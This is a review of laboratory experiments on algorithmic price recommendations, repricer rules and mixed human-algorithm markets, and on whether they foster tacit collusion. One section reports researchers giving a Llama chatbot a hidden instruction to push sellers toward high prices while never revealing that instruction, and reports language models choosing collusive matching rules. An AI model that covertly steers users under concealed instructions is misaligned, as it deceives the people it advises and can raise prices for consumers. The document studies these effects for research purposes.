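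Foros and Steen's *Vertical Control and Price Cycles in Gasoline Retailing* examines daily prices at individual Norwegian gasoline stations from 2003 to 2006. Every Monday around noon, stations all over the country raised their prices to the same level without knowing what their rivals were charging. That level matched the recommended prices published by the oil companies' head offices.

However, the Norwegian stations had little freedom to refuse. The four largest companies used a contract arrangement called price support to shift control of prices from independent retailers to the companies' head offices. The Monday increases therefore show that four companies can coordinate through published prices, but they are weak evidence of how independent sellers respond to advice they are free to ignore.

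### Two algorithms for three sellers

Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion*, gave competing sellers in a laboratory the same non-binding price recommendation in every round. Each market had three sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to make. Thirty computerized customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, paying at most 10. Prices were whole numbers from 1 to 10, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared the customers. The only equilibrium of a single round is a price of 1, and the monopoly price is 10.

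The 162 participants played three repeated games, each against new rivals. Each game had a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round. A third of the participants received no advice. The others saw recommendations from one of two algorithms, which this section calls the harsh rule and the soft rule.

The harsh rule works as follows:

1. Recommend 10 in the first round.
2. If all three sellers charged 10, recommend 10 again.
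3. If anyone charged another price, recommend 1 for the next three rounds, whatever the sellers charge in them.
4. Then recommend 10 again.

The soft rule reflects earlier evidence that people tend to punish mildly:

1. Recommend 10 in the first round.
2. If all three sellers charged the same price in the last round, whatever it was, recommend 10.
3. Otherwise, recommend the lowest price from the last round.

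Participants knew that all three sellers saw the same recommendation and that the algorithm aimed to maximize their joint profit over the whole game. They did not know the algorithm's rule but could learn it by playing.

The harsh rule needs three punishment rounds because undercutting is so profitable. If everyone charges 10, each seller serves ten customers and earns 100. A seller who cuts to 9 serves all thirty and earns 270. In a punishment round, each seller earns 10. Undercutting therefore brings 170 once and costs 90 in every punishment round. With T such rounds, following the advice is worthwhile if

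δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 170 / 90 ≈ 1.89,

where δ is the 95 percent chance of another round. The sum is 0.95 for one punishment round, 1.85 for two and 2.71 for three, so two rounds just fail to deter an undercut. (The appendix by Hunold and Werner gives the last sum as 2.59, a slip that does not change the conclusion.)

Under the soft rule, undercutting is always profitable if the others follow the advice. A seller who charges 9 earns 270. The algorithm then recommends 9 to everyone for one round, in which each seller earns 90, before returning to 10. Over these two rounds, undercutting is worth 270 + 0.95 × 90 = 355.5, compared with 195 for staying at 10.

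Under the algorithm that Normann and colleagues used, a seller who overrode a low recommendation could prolong the punishment. The harsh rule also avoids this problem, because the high recommendation always returns after three rounds.

### Advice that moved prices without raising the average

Recommendations influenced what participants charged. When the recommended price rose by one unit, the actual price rose by 0.22 under the soft rule and 0.57 under the harsh one. This gap had narrowed by the third game, when nearly all participants had seen the algorithm recommend a price of 1. Under both rules, the most common choice was to charge exactly the recommended price.

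But participants followed the advice least closely when it would have helped them most. When the algorithm recommended 10, they charged 3.55 less than that on average, and when it recommended a punishment, they charged 1.77 more than it recommended. According to the regression in the appendix, participants undercut a recommended 10 by much more under the soft rule (about 5.6) than under the harsh rule (about 1.6).

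In the first round, at least one seller deviated in 86.1 percent of the markets with recommendations. Deviation can be this common without widespread distrust. If three sellers each independently accept a recommendation with 52 percent probability, all three accept it only 14 percent of the time. One refusal is enough to lower the market price and trigger a punishment.

The table compares average market prices between groups of nine participants who met only each other. Each version of the experiment had six such groups.

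| | No advice | Harsh rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |
| Median group | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Lowest group | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Variance between groups | 0.65 | 4.85 | 0.34 |

Average prices under the harsh rule did not differ significantly from those in the human-only market. The soft rule lowered average prices by about 1.5, although it was designed to raise them.

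The average for the harsh rule combines two opposite patterns. In the groups with higher prices, sellers deviated at first, went through one punishment phase and then mostly stayed at the high price. In the other groups, someone undercut nearly every time the algorithm went back to recommending 10, so prices repeatedly jumped and collapsed. Prices in these groups stayed low in later games, even against new rivals.

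Hunold and Werner argue that this split, rather than a lack of data, explains why they found no average effect, but both probably matter. They estimate an average increase of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.90, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than 1 to a rise of about 2. The evidence for greater variance is stronger, and it means an authority could find that the same software is harmful in some towns but not in others.

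Under the soft rule, sellers kept undercutting each other. Suppose one seller charges 5 in the first round while the others charge 10. The algorithm then recommends 5 to everyone, which would earn each of them 50. A seller who charges 4 instead takes all the customers and earns 120, and the next recommendation is 4. In the first game, the algorithm took an average of 5.44 rounds after the first deviation to recommend 10 again, so the "soft" punishment lasted longer than the harsh one. In many markets, all three sellers ended up charging 1. Since their prices were equal, the algorithm kept recommending 10, but the sellers ignored it.

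This failure suggests that a platform that wants cheaper products could offer its sellers advice like the soft rule to make them compete harder, a use the researchers had not planned. However, the participants believed that the algorithm was there to raise their profits, and real sellers would probably stop following the advice once they noticed that it lowered them.

### Sellers who are willing to punish

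Part of the difference between markets may come from the people in them. After the last game, participants rated how willing they were to punish unfair behaviour even if doing so left them worse off. Hunold and Werner converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them within each market.

Without advice, markets with more punitive sellers had lower prices. People who retaliate but cannot agree on when to stop tend to stay in a price war. With recommendations, this relationship disappeared or reversed, perhaps because all sellers could see from the recommendations when the punishment was over. Compared with the human-only market, the harsh rule lowered prices by an estimated 2.44 where sellers were least willing to punish. It raised prices by an estimated 2.10 where they were most willing, but this increase is not statistically significant.

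The evidence that advice backfires among mild-mannered sellers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps vengeful ones collude. Even the first result is tentative. Participants answered the questions after playing, so a bitter price war could have affected their answers. Hunold and Werner also looked at five other traits, and a similar link with patience had disappeared by the third game. Willingness to punish and the type of advice together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in prices. Still, the researchers reasonably warn that a software provider that knew which sellers respond well to collusive advice could give it only to them.

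### What a platform knows and what it wants

Hunold and Werner consider their experiment a conservative test because their algorithms had no information about the market that the sellers lacked. Commercial recommendations often contain useful information about demand, which gives sellers another reason to follow them.

*Algorithm Design Meets Information Design* (Hickok, 2024) analyses a platform that takes a share of its sellers' revenue, can learn more about demand than they can, and decides how much to reveal through its price recommendations. Hickok proves that, with linear demand, the platform does best by revealing everything, whether the sellers compete or collude. The platform wants to maximize revenue while the sellers want to maximize profit, but the gain from fitting prices closely to demand outweighs this conflict of interest. Full disclosure is the worst possible outcome for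 consumers, because they benefit when sellers do not know exactly how much they can charge.

In this model, sellers follow the recommendation because it is the price they would choose if they knew demand themselves. Prices can therefore hurt consumers even if sellers don't punish one another or share a plan. Hickok also simulated a market of two self-learning pricing algorithms that received recommendations. Informative recommendations reduced consumer surplus (what buyers are willing to pay minus what they actually pay) by 31 percent compared with random recommendations. A little under half of that loss arose because the algorithms became better at sustaining prices above the competitive level.

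Hickok concludes that a regulator concerned only with consumers should ban such recommendations. That conclusion depends on what the platform would do instead. Earlier work by Pavlov and Berman, which Hickok discusses, found that recommendations can benefit consumers if the platform would otherwise set all the prices itself.

A platform may also have reason to recommend collusive prices on purpose. Hillenbrand and colleagues note that a platform that charges commission gains directly from higher prices, and that a software company keeps its subscribers by making them more profitable. They see the same incentive behind ready-made pricing strategies that many sellers can adopt.

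Hunold and Werner argue in their appendix that a monopoly platform can earn more with collusive price recommendations than with a high commission alone. If a seller has a cost of c per unit and pays a share r of its revenue to the platform, it sets its price as if the cost were c / (1 − r). A higher commission therefore raises prices unless c is zero, but it also reduces sellers' profits until some of them leave. Collusive recommendations, by contrast, can raise prices while leaving the sellers better off.

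When a software company supplies several competitors, high prices do not show whether the firms adopted the software independently or as part of a common plan. Harrington (2024) proposes a way to tell the difference. In his model, the adopters' average price rises with their number if they coordinated their decisions to adopt, but does not depend on their number if they decided independently.

### Private advice in a market for quantities

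In a second experiment, collusive advice did push a market away from competition, even though each seller received a different recommendation. For *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) recruited 185 people in Britain through an online platform and analysed the choices of 129 of them. Participants played in groups of three, each acting as a firm that chose how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

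If a firm's two rivals together produce R, its most profitable quantity is (99 − R) / 2. When all three firms choose this best reply, each produces 24.75 and earns 613 per round. If they colluded to act as a single monopolist, each would cut production to 16.5 and earn 817.

The game lasted 25 rounds, and each group played under one of four conditions:

- **No advice.** Participants chose quantities by themselves.
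- **Private accurate advice.** The algorithm recommended to each participant the best reply to what the two rivals had produced in the previous round, plus a little random noise.
- **Shared accurate advice.** All three participants saw the average of their three best replies.
- **Private collusive advice.** The algorithm subtracted 8.25, the difference between the competitive and the monopoly quantity, from each participant's best reply.

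Participants knew whether their advice was private or shared, but nobody told them that some of it was biased. The table gives the quantities and profits per firm that the researchers' regressions imply.

| Advice | Quantity, average | Quantity, last round | Profit, average | Profit, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 27.7 | 482 | 435 |
| Private, accurate | 25.1 | 24.9 | 541 | 591 |
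| Shared, accurate | 27.3 | 27.5 | 451 | 448 |
| Private, collusive | 23.5 | 21.5 | 583 | 700 |

By the last round, firms with collusive advice produced much less than firms without advice and earned about 60 percent more. These quantities imply a market price of about 35, compared with 17 without advice and 25.75 in the competitive equilibrium. Over the whole game, however, even the firms with collusive advice earned less than the competitive profit of 613. All the advised groups began with a random recommendation of around 55 units, which led to overproduction.

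The comparison with the human-only market overstates the effect of the bias. Without advice, participants unexpectedly drifted towards the point at which nobody makes a profit, and accurate private advice alone closed almost half of the gap in last-round quantities. It is fairer to compare biased private advice with accurate private advice. In that comparison, the bias lowered production by 3.4 units, which is statistically significant (p = 0.042), and raised profit by 109, which is not quite significant (p = 0.086).

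Rebholz and colleagues note that participants did not reduce output all the way to the monopoly quantity. Following the advice would not have taken them there. If all three firms produce q, the biased recommendation is (99 − 2q) / 2 − 8.25, or 41.25 − q, so they can all keep following it only if q is about 20.6. At the monopoly quantity of 16.5, the algorithm would have recommended that each firm expand to 24.75. The last-round average of 21.5 is therefore close to the lowest output that this advice could sustain. Individual participants followed the advice less closely than the average suggests, choosing quantities about 6.5 units away from their recommendations throughout the game.

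For budget reasons, the researchers did not test collusive advice that all three firms share. They think it would probably work too, and cite Hunold and Werner as evidence that shared advice can help sellers collude on prices. That experiment supports the claim only for some markets, since shared advice did not raise prices on average. Sharing also did not help when the advice was accurate, as participants with shared advice produced about as much as those with no advice. The researchers suggest that people may trust advice more when they regard it as their own.

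### Why the two experiments disagree

The type of competition probably explains much of the difference. In the pricing experiment, the seller with the lowest of three prices took the whole market, so if one seller cut its price from 10 to 9, its profit rose from 100 to 270 and the others' fell to zero. In the quantity experiment, deviating brought a smaller proportional gain and took less profit from rivals. A firm that abandoned the monopoly quantity for its best reply raised its profit from 817 to 1,089, while its rivals still earned 545.

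Partial acceptance also affects price and quantity markets differently. If two of three sellers follow a recommended price of 10 and the third charges 5, the market price is 5. If two of three firms cut production as advised and the third does not, total output still falls and the price still rises. A group can therefore coordinate on quantities even if no one follows the advice closely. However, earlier research that Rebholz and colleagues cite found that people generally collude more easily when they set prices than when they set quantities. Any advantage of the quantity market would then have to come from adding up firms' output, which lets partly followed advice still affect the price.

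Punishment is a less convincing explanation. The algorithm in the quantity experiment never recommended retaliation. If a rival overproduced, it advised the others to produce less and make room. Punishments gave Hunold and Werner's participants a lot of trouble, but there is no sign that removing them would have made the advice succeed. Hunold and Werner also tested an algorithm that recommended 10 in every round whatever happened, and another that recommended only one round of punishment. Prices under both were similar to those in the human-only market, although with only 36 participants, these tests could have missed a moderate effect.

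Rebholz and colleagues describe low production and high profits as hallmarks of tacit collusion. But if collusion requires that firms hold back for fear of retaliation, their experiment does not demonstrate it, because punishment was absent. Participants may have been drawn towards the number on the screen, as people often are when they estimate something after seeing an arbitrary figure. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

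What participants knew about the advice may also matter. Hunold and Werner's participants knew that the algorithm was meant to produce high joint profits and that their rivals saw the same recommended price. Sellers need this knowledge to coordinate, but they can also use it to work out exactly which price to undercut. In the quantity experiment, the recommendation looked like personal advice on how to earn more, and little in the results would have exposed the bias. Producing 8.25 units less than the best reply costs a firm about 68 (8.25²) per round, or about a tenth of the competitive profit. In the pricing experiment, a seller who accepted a recommended price of 10 while a rival undercut it earned nothing in that round and saw why.

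The stakes differed too. Hunold and Werner's participants earned 10.73 euros on average from their decisions, whereas participants in the quantity experiment used their profits to buy tickets in a lottery for four prizes of £15. People may accept a suggestion more quickly when they have less to lose.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a single explanation. A useful follow-up would repeat the quantity experiment, give all three firms the same collusive advice, and tell participants in half of the markets about the bias. If the informed participants stopped following the advice, disclosing an advisory algorithm's objective would protect competition. If they followed it more closely, because each now expected the others to restrict output too, disclosure would help them collude.

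## Choosing a pricing rule in advance

Many sellers on online marketplaces choose a pricing rule, such as matching the cheapest competitor, and never approve individual prices. A program called a repricer applies the rule until someone changes it, so the seller controls prices only between runs. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) classifies repricers, which range from fixed rules to self-learning programs. Fixed rules are still far more common in online retail, according to research that Hillenbrand and colleagues cite.

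Pricing rules chosen in advance can raise or lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2026) found that firms that started using repricers cut their prices by about 17 percent, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent. But it also found that "resetting" rules, which repricing companies developed to regularly raise the price and get competitors to follow, are effective. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay show that rules that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. One reason is that a price cut wins few customers if the rival's software responds at once.

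The outcome therefore depends heavily on which rules people pick. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how a software provider can influence that choice.

### The market and the dashboard

In each period, two sellers compete for one customer, who buys one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the sale goes to one of them at random. The product costs nothing to make, and prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10. Both sellers set a price in the first period and then take turns, so only one can change its price in each later period.

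The competitive price is 2, because neither seller can charge less and a seller who charges more loses the sale. At that price each seller earns 1 per period on average, compared with 5 if both charge 10.

Participants did not set these prices themselves. They filled in a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers, which asked for four things:

- a starting price
- what to do after making the sale
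- what to do after losing it
- what to do if the rule would take the price below 2 or above 10.

After a sale or a loss, the rule could keep the old price, switch to a fixed price, change the seller's own price by a set amount, or set a price relative to the rival's. These options allow 67,068 different rules.

Once both sellers had submitted a rule, a computer played out all 50 periods at once. Participants then saw a chart of the prices and both sellers' average profits, and could revise their rules for the next game. Each pair played five games. The analysis covers 966 people recruited online, or 483 pairs. Each person received £4 plus £1.50 for every point of average profit in one randomly chosen game.

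Any price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium of this game. Two sellers can sustain 10, for example, if each keeps its price after a sale and matches the rival's price after a loss. Their cooperation cannot unravel from the last round backwards, because a dashboard rule treats every period after the first alike, so a seller cannot use it to undercut only in the last round. In most games with a known last round, each seller would plan to undercut in that round, then in the round before it, and so on until no cooperation was left.

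### Six versions of the dashboard

Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly assigned the pairs to six versions of the dashboard. All six allowed the same rules and differed only in the help they offered. The last column of the table comes from a simulation, described below, in which rules from each version played against rules that people had built without help.

| Help offered | Average price | Average price against unaided rivals |
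|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 3.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 3.18 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 3.56 |
| Warning and a chatbot that repeated it | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 3.53 |
| Warning and a one-click coordinating rule | 5.28 | 3.86 |

The warning was a short text above the dashboard. It said that constant undercutting could start a price war and leave both sellers worse off, and it gave four tips: start near the maximum price, raise the price after a sale, match the rival after a loss, and return to the maximum when the price falls too low. It also said the other seller could see the same text. Its effect may therefore come from the message about price wars, the tips, or knowing that the rival could see them too.

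Real vendors write in much the same way. The repricing company Aura warns its customers about a race to the bottom. Seller Snap, another repricing company, tells its customers that cooperating pays better than always pricing a penny below the competition.

All four versions with the warning raised prices significantly compared with the dashboard without help, but the neutral chatbot did not. The one-click rule raised prices most, by 54 percent, and significantly more than the warning alone. Its average price of 5.28 was still only about 40 percent of the way from the competitive price to the maximum.

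Participants in the one-click version read that starting at 10 and always matching the other seller's price would keep profits high if both sellers did it. They could fill in these recommended settings with a single button. About 40 percent of the rules in this version were matching rules, compared with 8 percent when participants had no help. The recommendation had a large effect on prices even though most participants built a different kind of rule.

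The menu, by contrast, raised prices no more than the warning did. Its three rules were to match the rival, to undercut the rival every time, and to undercut until the price reached the bottom and then jump back to 10. About 23 percent of the rules chosen in this version were undercutting rules, which pulled prices down again.

The rule that jumps back to 10 is surprisingly profitable. If two sellers use it and cut by one unit at a time, the market price falls from 9 to 2, stays at 2 for one more period while one seller resets, and starts again at 9. The price averages 46 / 9, or about 5.1, over this nine-period cycle. Participants rarely devised such rules themselves, but about 30 percent of the rules in the menu version were of this kind. Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that these cycles occur in real markets mainly because repricing companies promote them.

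### Matching against matching and against undercutting

If two sellers both start at 10 and always match each other's price, the price stays at 10 for all 50 periods, and each seller earns 250 on average.

Now suppose one seller matches and the other undercuts by one unit whenever it can. Both start at 10, and the undercutter changes its price first. Where prices are equal, the table shows average profits.

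| Period | Matcher charges | Undercutter charges | Matcher earns | Undercutter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 17 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 per period | 1 per period |

Both sellers reach the competitive price by period 17 and stay there for the rest of the game. The undercutter earns 104 in total and the matcher 60, but the undercutter would have earned 250 by matching. Since participants saw both sellers' profits after each game, an undercutter could easily have seen earning more than the rival as a success.

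A matcher who could step in during play might return to a price of 10 in period 3 to signal a truce, but in this experiment the matcher has to wait until the game is over. The same restriction protects high prices, because nobody can disturb two matching rules that have settled at 10. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, participants who could override each recommendation often caused such disturbances. Real sellers can usually change their rule at any time, so they fall somewhere between the two experiments, depending on how closely they watch their prices.

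### Starting prices and lenient rules

Matching can hold a price but cannot raise it above the higher of the two starting prices. If two sellers match, but one starts at 10 and the other at 6, the outcome depends on who moves first. If the seller at 6 moves first, it copies the 10 and both stay there. Otherwise the seller at 10 copies the 6, and the price is 6 for the remaining 49 periods. If both sellers keep their price after a sale and match only after losing a sale, they always end up at the lower starting price.

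This helps explain why starting prices matter so much in the data. The dashboard version accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in market prices. Adding the lower of the two sellers' starting prices raises this to 30 percent, and the differences between versions are no longer significant. So the warnings and ready-made rules raised prices mainly in markets where both sellers started high.

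Market prices also depended on how lenient the rules were. Hillenbrand and colleagues measured a rule's leniency by the average price it would set across all the situations it could reach. A rule that raises its price after a sale is lenient, while one that always undercuts is harsh. Starting prices and leniency together explain 48 percent of the variation in market prices. They also reinforce each other, since a high starting price does little to keep prices high if one of the rules undercuts, and two lenient rules may keep prices low if they start low.

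These regressions cannot fully separate the two causes. Each participant chose the starting price and the rest of the rule at the same time, and someone who wants to cooperate will probably choose both a high starting price and a lenient rule. Randomly assigning starting prices and letting participants choose the rest of the rule would show how much the starting price matters by itself.

The effects did not fade with experience. Average prices showed no trend over the five games in any version, and in the fifth game they were still significantly higher with the menu and the one-click rule than without help. However, participants kept the same partner throughout, so they could have chosen a rule to reward or punish the partner's previous one. The theoretical analysis treats each game as separate and so leaves out this possibility.

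### Rivals who use a different dashboard

In these games both sellers had the same version of the dashboard, much like competitors who buy their software from the same company. To test whether the effects depend on this, Hillenbrand and colleagues used the rules from the first game. For each version, they simulated every pairing of a rule built with that version and a rule built without help. The results are in the last column of the table of dashboard versions.

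Every version with the warning still raised prices significantly. A vendor can therefore push up prices in a market even if only one of the sellers uses its software. However, the increases were only a third to a half as large as when both sellers had the same help. The one-click rule, for example, raised the price by 0.63 in these pairings, compared with 1.85 in the original markets. (The comparison is rough, because the original figures average over all five games.)

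The researchers conclude that the effects do not result from coordination within pairs, but their figures support a weaker claim. Some of the effect remains when the rival has not received the same help, though probably more than half of it disappears. That loss makes particular sense for the one-click rule, since copying the other seller's price does little to keep prices high if that seller undercuts.

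### Language models as advisers and as sellers

The chatbot in the experiment ran on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In the neutral version, the researchers instructed it to explain the game, discuss the consequences of different choices and promote no particular rule. In the other version, they instructed it to encourage high and stable prices throughout the conversation and never to reveal this instruction. The hidden instruction made almost no difference, perhaps because participants could already read the same advice in the warning.

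Many participants also ignored the chatbot. In the neutral version, 62 percent wrote to it in the first game and 25 percent in the fifth. In the version with the warning, the share fell from 51 to 19 percent. The hidden instruction may have had some effect in pairs where both sellers had used the chatbot at least once. Prices in these pairs were 0.93 higher than without help, compared with an increase of 0.70 from the warning alone, but the difference is not statistically significant. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so they may already have differed from the others.

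Fish and colleagues found that language models can keep prices above the competitive level when they set every price themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues instead asked models to fill in the dashboard, without a warning or a ready-made rule, and leave it unchanged for 50 periods, as the human participants did. By contrast, the models that Keppo and colleagues studied saw their previous plan in every round and could revise it.

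The researchers tested Llama and two much newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. They ran each of the newer models with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. They tested 50 pairs for each of these five set-ups. Llama produced the lowest prices, below those of people without help. GLM-5 with reasoning produced the highest, above those in every human version. Most of the models chose a matching rule with a high starting price, and the reasoning models did so most often.

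The researchers also combined the five set-ups in every possible way, with five pairs for each combination:

| Sellers | Pairs | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 15 | 5.20 |
| At least one not reasoning | 60 | 3.14 |
| All combinations | 75 | 3.55 |

The figure of 3.14 follows from the other two. High prices thus seem to require both sellers to reason, as the example of the matcher and the undercutter suggests. But 15 pairs of only two models are a small sample for a claim about reasoning models in general.

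People without help charged much less than pairs of reasoning models (3.43 against 5.20), so replacing people with these models would probably raise prices. But with the one-click rule, people charged about as much as the reasoning models. Hillenbrand and colleagues argue that human control can still limit collusive prices, but that it also lets the software provider influence prices, because people respond to warnings and defaults.

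The experiment cannot show whether choosing a rule in advance raises prices compared with a human-only market, because participants in every version chose rules instead of setting each price by hand. The results also cannot be compared directly with those of Normann and colleagues, whose market had simultaneous pricing, different price limits and new partners in every game.

### Why the chatbot result says little about stronger advisers

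Prices were slightly lower, though not significantly so, in pairs where both sellers had consulted the neutral chatbot. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that this may be because the chatbot ran on Llama, which was the least collusive of the models when it chose rules for itself. The result therefore does not show that advice from language models in general is harmless.

A reasoning model in the same role might well recommend starting high and matching the rival, as such models chose to do themselves. This strategy is close to the one-click rule, which was the most effective help in the experiment. Competitors who consulted the model separately could end up with compatible rules even if the provider had not instructed it to favour high prices and it was only trying to give each seller good advice.

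It is hard to predict how far prices would rise. An adviser has an effect only if people consult it and accept what it proposes, and by the fifth game three quarters of participants no longer wrote to the neutral chatbot. They might have consulted a better adviser more often. The simplest test would be to repeat the experiment with a reasoning model in place of Llama and everything else unchanged.

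### Instructions to programmers

Some firms have a pricing algorithm written for them, which puts the manager a step further from setting the price. For *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors*, Ershov and Lyons (2025) collected such algorithms from freelance programmers on Upwork and from a language model. On average, the algorithms were less sophisticated than the Q-learning programs in the theoretical literature. The greatest risk of supracompetitive prices came from algorithms that misjudged how demand depends on price.

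Suppose, for example, that a seller has no costs and no competitors, and can sell 100 − 5p units on a weekday and 120 − 5p on a weekend day, where p is the price. The most profitable prices are 10 on weekdays, when the seller sells 50 units, and 12 on weekend days, when it sells 60. A program that receives these figures but doesn't account for the day of the week will estimate that sales rise with price, and will recommend charging more. If the seller raised the weekday price to 15, it would sell only 25 units, and its profit for the day would fall from 500 to 375.

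Ershov and Lyons also found that a short, non-technical prompt about economic fundamentals helped the human programmers produce algorithms that set prices closer to the competitive level. It did so by correcting a mistake that also hurts the seller. In the dashboard experiment, by contrast, a few sentences of advice had pushed prices up.

A manager who checked the program in the weekend example for signs of collusion would find none, because the program doesn't use competitors' prices. The manager would immediately see the error by checking how the program predicts a price increase would affect sales.

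## People who set prices by hand against algorithms

Unlike managers who override recommendations or choose a pricing rule, some sellers have no algorithm and set every price themselves while some of their rivals use software. Sellers without an algorithm can undercut the algorithms in any round. If prices stay high because the algorithms would punish undercutting, a single seller who undercuts anyway might bring prices down for everyone.

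In experiments, this happens in some markets but not others, depending largely on the number of sellers, how the algorithm responds to being undercut, and whether the person wants to undercut at all.

### A forgiving algorithm among three sellers

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, compared markets of three people with markets of two people and one algorithm. Their 309 participants in Düsseldorf and Bonn could charge only 100 or 60. Twenty-four computerized customers bought from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied at the lowest price shared them. The table shows what a seller earned in one round.

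| | Both rivals charge 100 | One rival charges 100 | Both rivals charge 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 100 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller charges 60 | 1,440 | 720 | 480 |

In a single round, charging 60 is always better, but participants played three repeated games of 20 to 24 rounds.

The algorithm is a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It charges 100 in the first round. After that, it charges 100 if both rivals did so in the previous round and 60 if neither did. If only one did, it charges either price with equal probability. A participant who made no decisions received the algorithm's profits, so undercutting it still cost another person money.

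Some participants knew whether their market contained an algorithm. The others knew only that there was a 50 percent chance that it did. The table shows how often sellers charged 100 in rounds 6 to 19, counting both people's and the algorithm's choices.

| | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, uncertain | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Two people and an algorithm, uncertain | 11% | 40% | 51% |
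| Three people, informed | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Two people and an algorithm, informed | 16% | 30% | 38% |

The algorithm did not raise the share of high prices in the first game. In the third, it raised the share by an estimated 19 percentage points for informed and uncertain participants combined. Over all three games, the increase was 14 points for uncertain participants, which is statistically significant, and about 3 points for informed ones, which is not. Part of the increase comes from the algorithm's own choices, but the ranking of the four versions over all three games stays the same when the researchers count only people's choices.

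Normann and Sternberg conclude that "we cannot rely on humans to discipline the collusive behavior of algorithms." Their results support this only in comparison with a human-only market. Three copies of their algorithm would charge 100 in every round, though they did not test such a market. In even the most collusive version of the experiment, all three sellers charged 60 in about half of the third game's rounds. The two people prevented much of the coordination that full automation would have produced, but prices were still higher than among three people.

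### Why the algorithm helped and its owner lost

The algorithm's main contribution was to give up low prices more readily than people did. Participants who had undercut two cooperating rivals went back to 100 in the next round only 29 percent of the time, while the algorithm would always have gone back. When one rival had charged 100 and the other 60, people charged 100 26 percent of the time and the algorithm did so half the time. But the algorithm never charged 100 after both rivals had charged 60, whereas participants who had just tried the high price alone tried it again 42 percent of the time.

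Firms with the algorithm earned less than their rivals. For example, if all three sellers charge 100 and one person then cuts to 60, that person earns 1,440 and the others earn nothing. In the next round, the algorithm has a 50% chance of charging 100. If it does and both people charge 60, its owner again earns nothing, while each person earns 720 instead of the 480 they would earn if all three charged 60. Normann and Sternberg point out that each firm would therefore prefer its rivals to adopt such an algorithm first.

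This forgiveness also makes undercutting slightly more attractive. If the people in the market use grim trigger, the minimum patience δ that sustains the high price is 0.67 with three people and 0.69 with two people and the algorithm. Normann and Sternberg argue that the algorithm raises prices because it is predictable. With the algorithm in the market, each person has to trust only one other person instead of two.

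### What people expect of an algorithm

The effect was weaker among informed participants, possibly because people expect algorithms to compete harder. The difference between informed and uncertain participants was not significant, but the uncertain participants' guesses also suggest this expectation. At the end, they estimated the probability that their market had included an algorithm, and they earned more for accurate answers. Their average estimate was 58 percent in human-only markets and 46 percent in markets with an algorithm. Participants who had been through more rounds of failed coordination were more likely to suspect an algorithm.

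Farjam and Kirchkamp, as summarized by Normann and Sternberg, found in a laboratory asset market that merely expecting algorithmic traders changed how people traded. They suggest that people see algorithms as more rational than human traders. In the pricing experiment, participants played three long games and had time to learn from what their rivals actually did, which may have weakened the effect of such expectations.

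### From two sellers to three

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, varied both the number of sellers and the number of algorithms. The market and the algorithm's rule were the ones that Normann and colleagues later used in their study of overrides: the algorithm charges the monopoly price of 4 if all sellers charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charges 1. (With three sellers, a few rare situations lead to a different price.)

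Participants knew which sellers were algorithms but not what rule the algorithms followed. They played three games. In mixed markets, other participants received the algorithms' profits. The table shows the average market price over all three games. The prices for markets without people come from simulations.

| Number of algorithms | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
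| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price. Replacing the second person as well raised it by more than half.

With three sellers, the first algorithm seems to have lowered prices, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). A second algorithm raised them again. The price was 2.48 in markets with one person and two algorithms, which is not significantly different from the 2.26 in simulated markets with three algorithms. This suggests that a lone human seller did not curb coordination.

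That comparison is misleading, because the participants faced a much more effective algorithm than those in most of the simulated markets. Werner chose it as a firm buying software might, for its profitability and its resistance to exploitation. The figure of 2.26 is an average over 1,000 simulations with the same learning settings, in which only about 1 percent of the algorithms learned the selected rule. Three copies of the selected algorithm would charge 4, but the price was 2.48 when a person replaced one of them.

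### Different people, different prices

The averages combine markets with very different prices. Werner estimated the share of participants who used each of several strategies in the last game. The table also lists the market price each strategy produces after the opening round if the participant follows it without error.

| Participant's strategy | Resulting market price | Share with one algorithm | Share with two algorithms |
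|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 2 on average | 29% | 29% |
| Always charge 1 | 1 | 10% | 22% |

(In the market with two algorithms, an estimated 2 percent alternated between 2 and 1.)

About half or more of the participants thus cooperated with the algorithms, and whether a lone human seller breaks the coordination depends heavily on the person.

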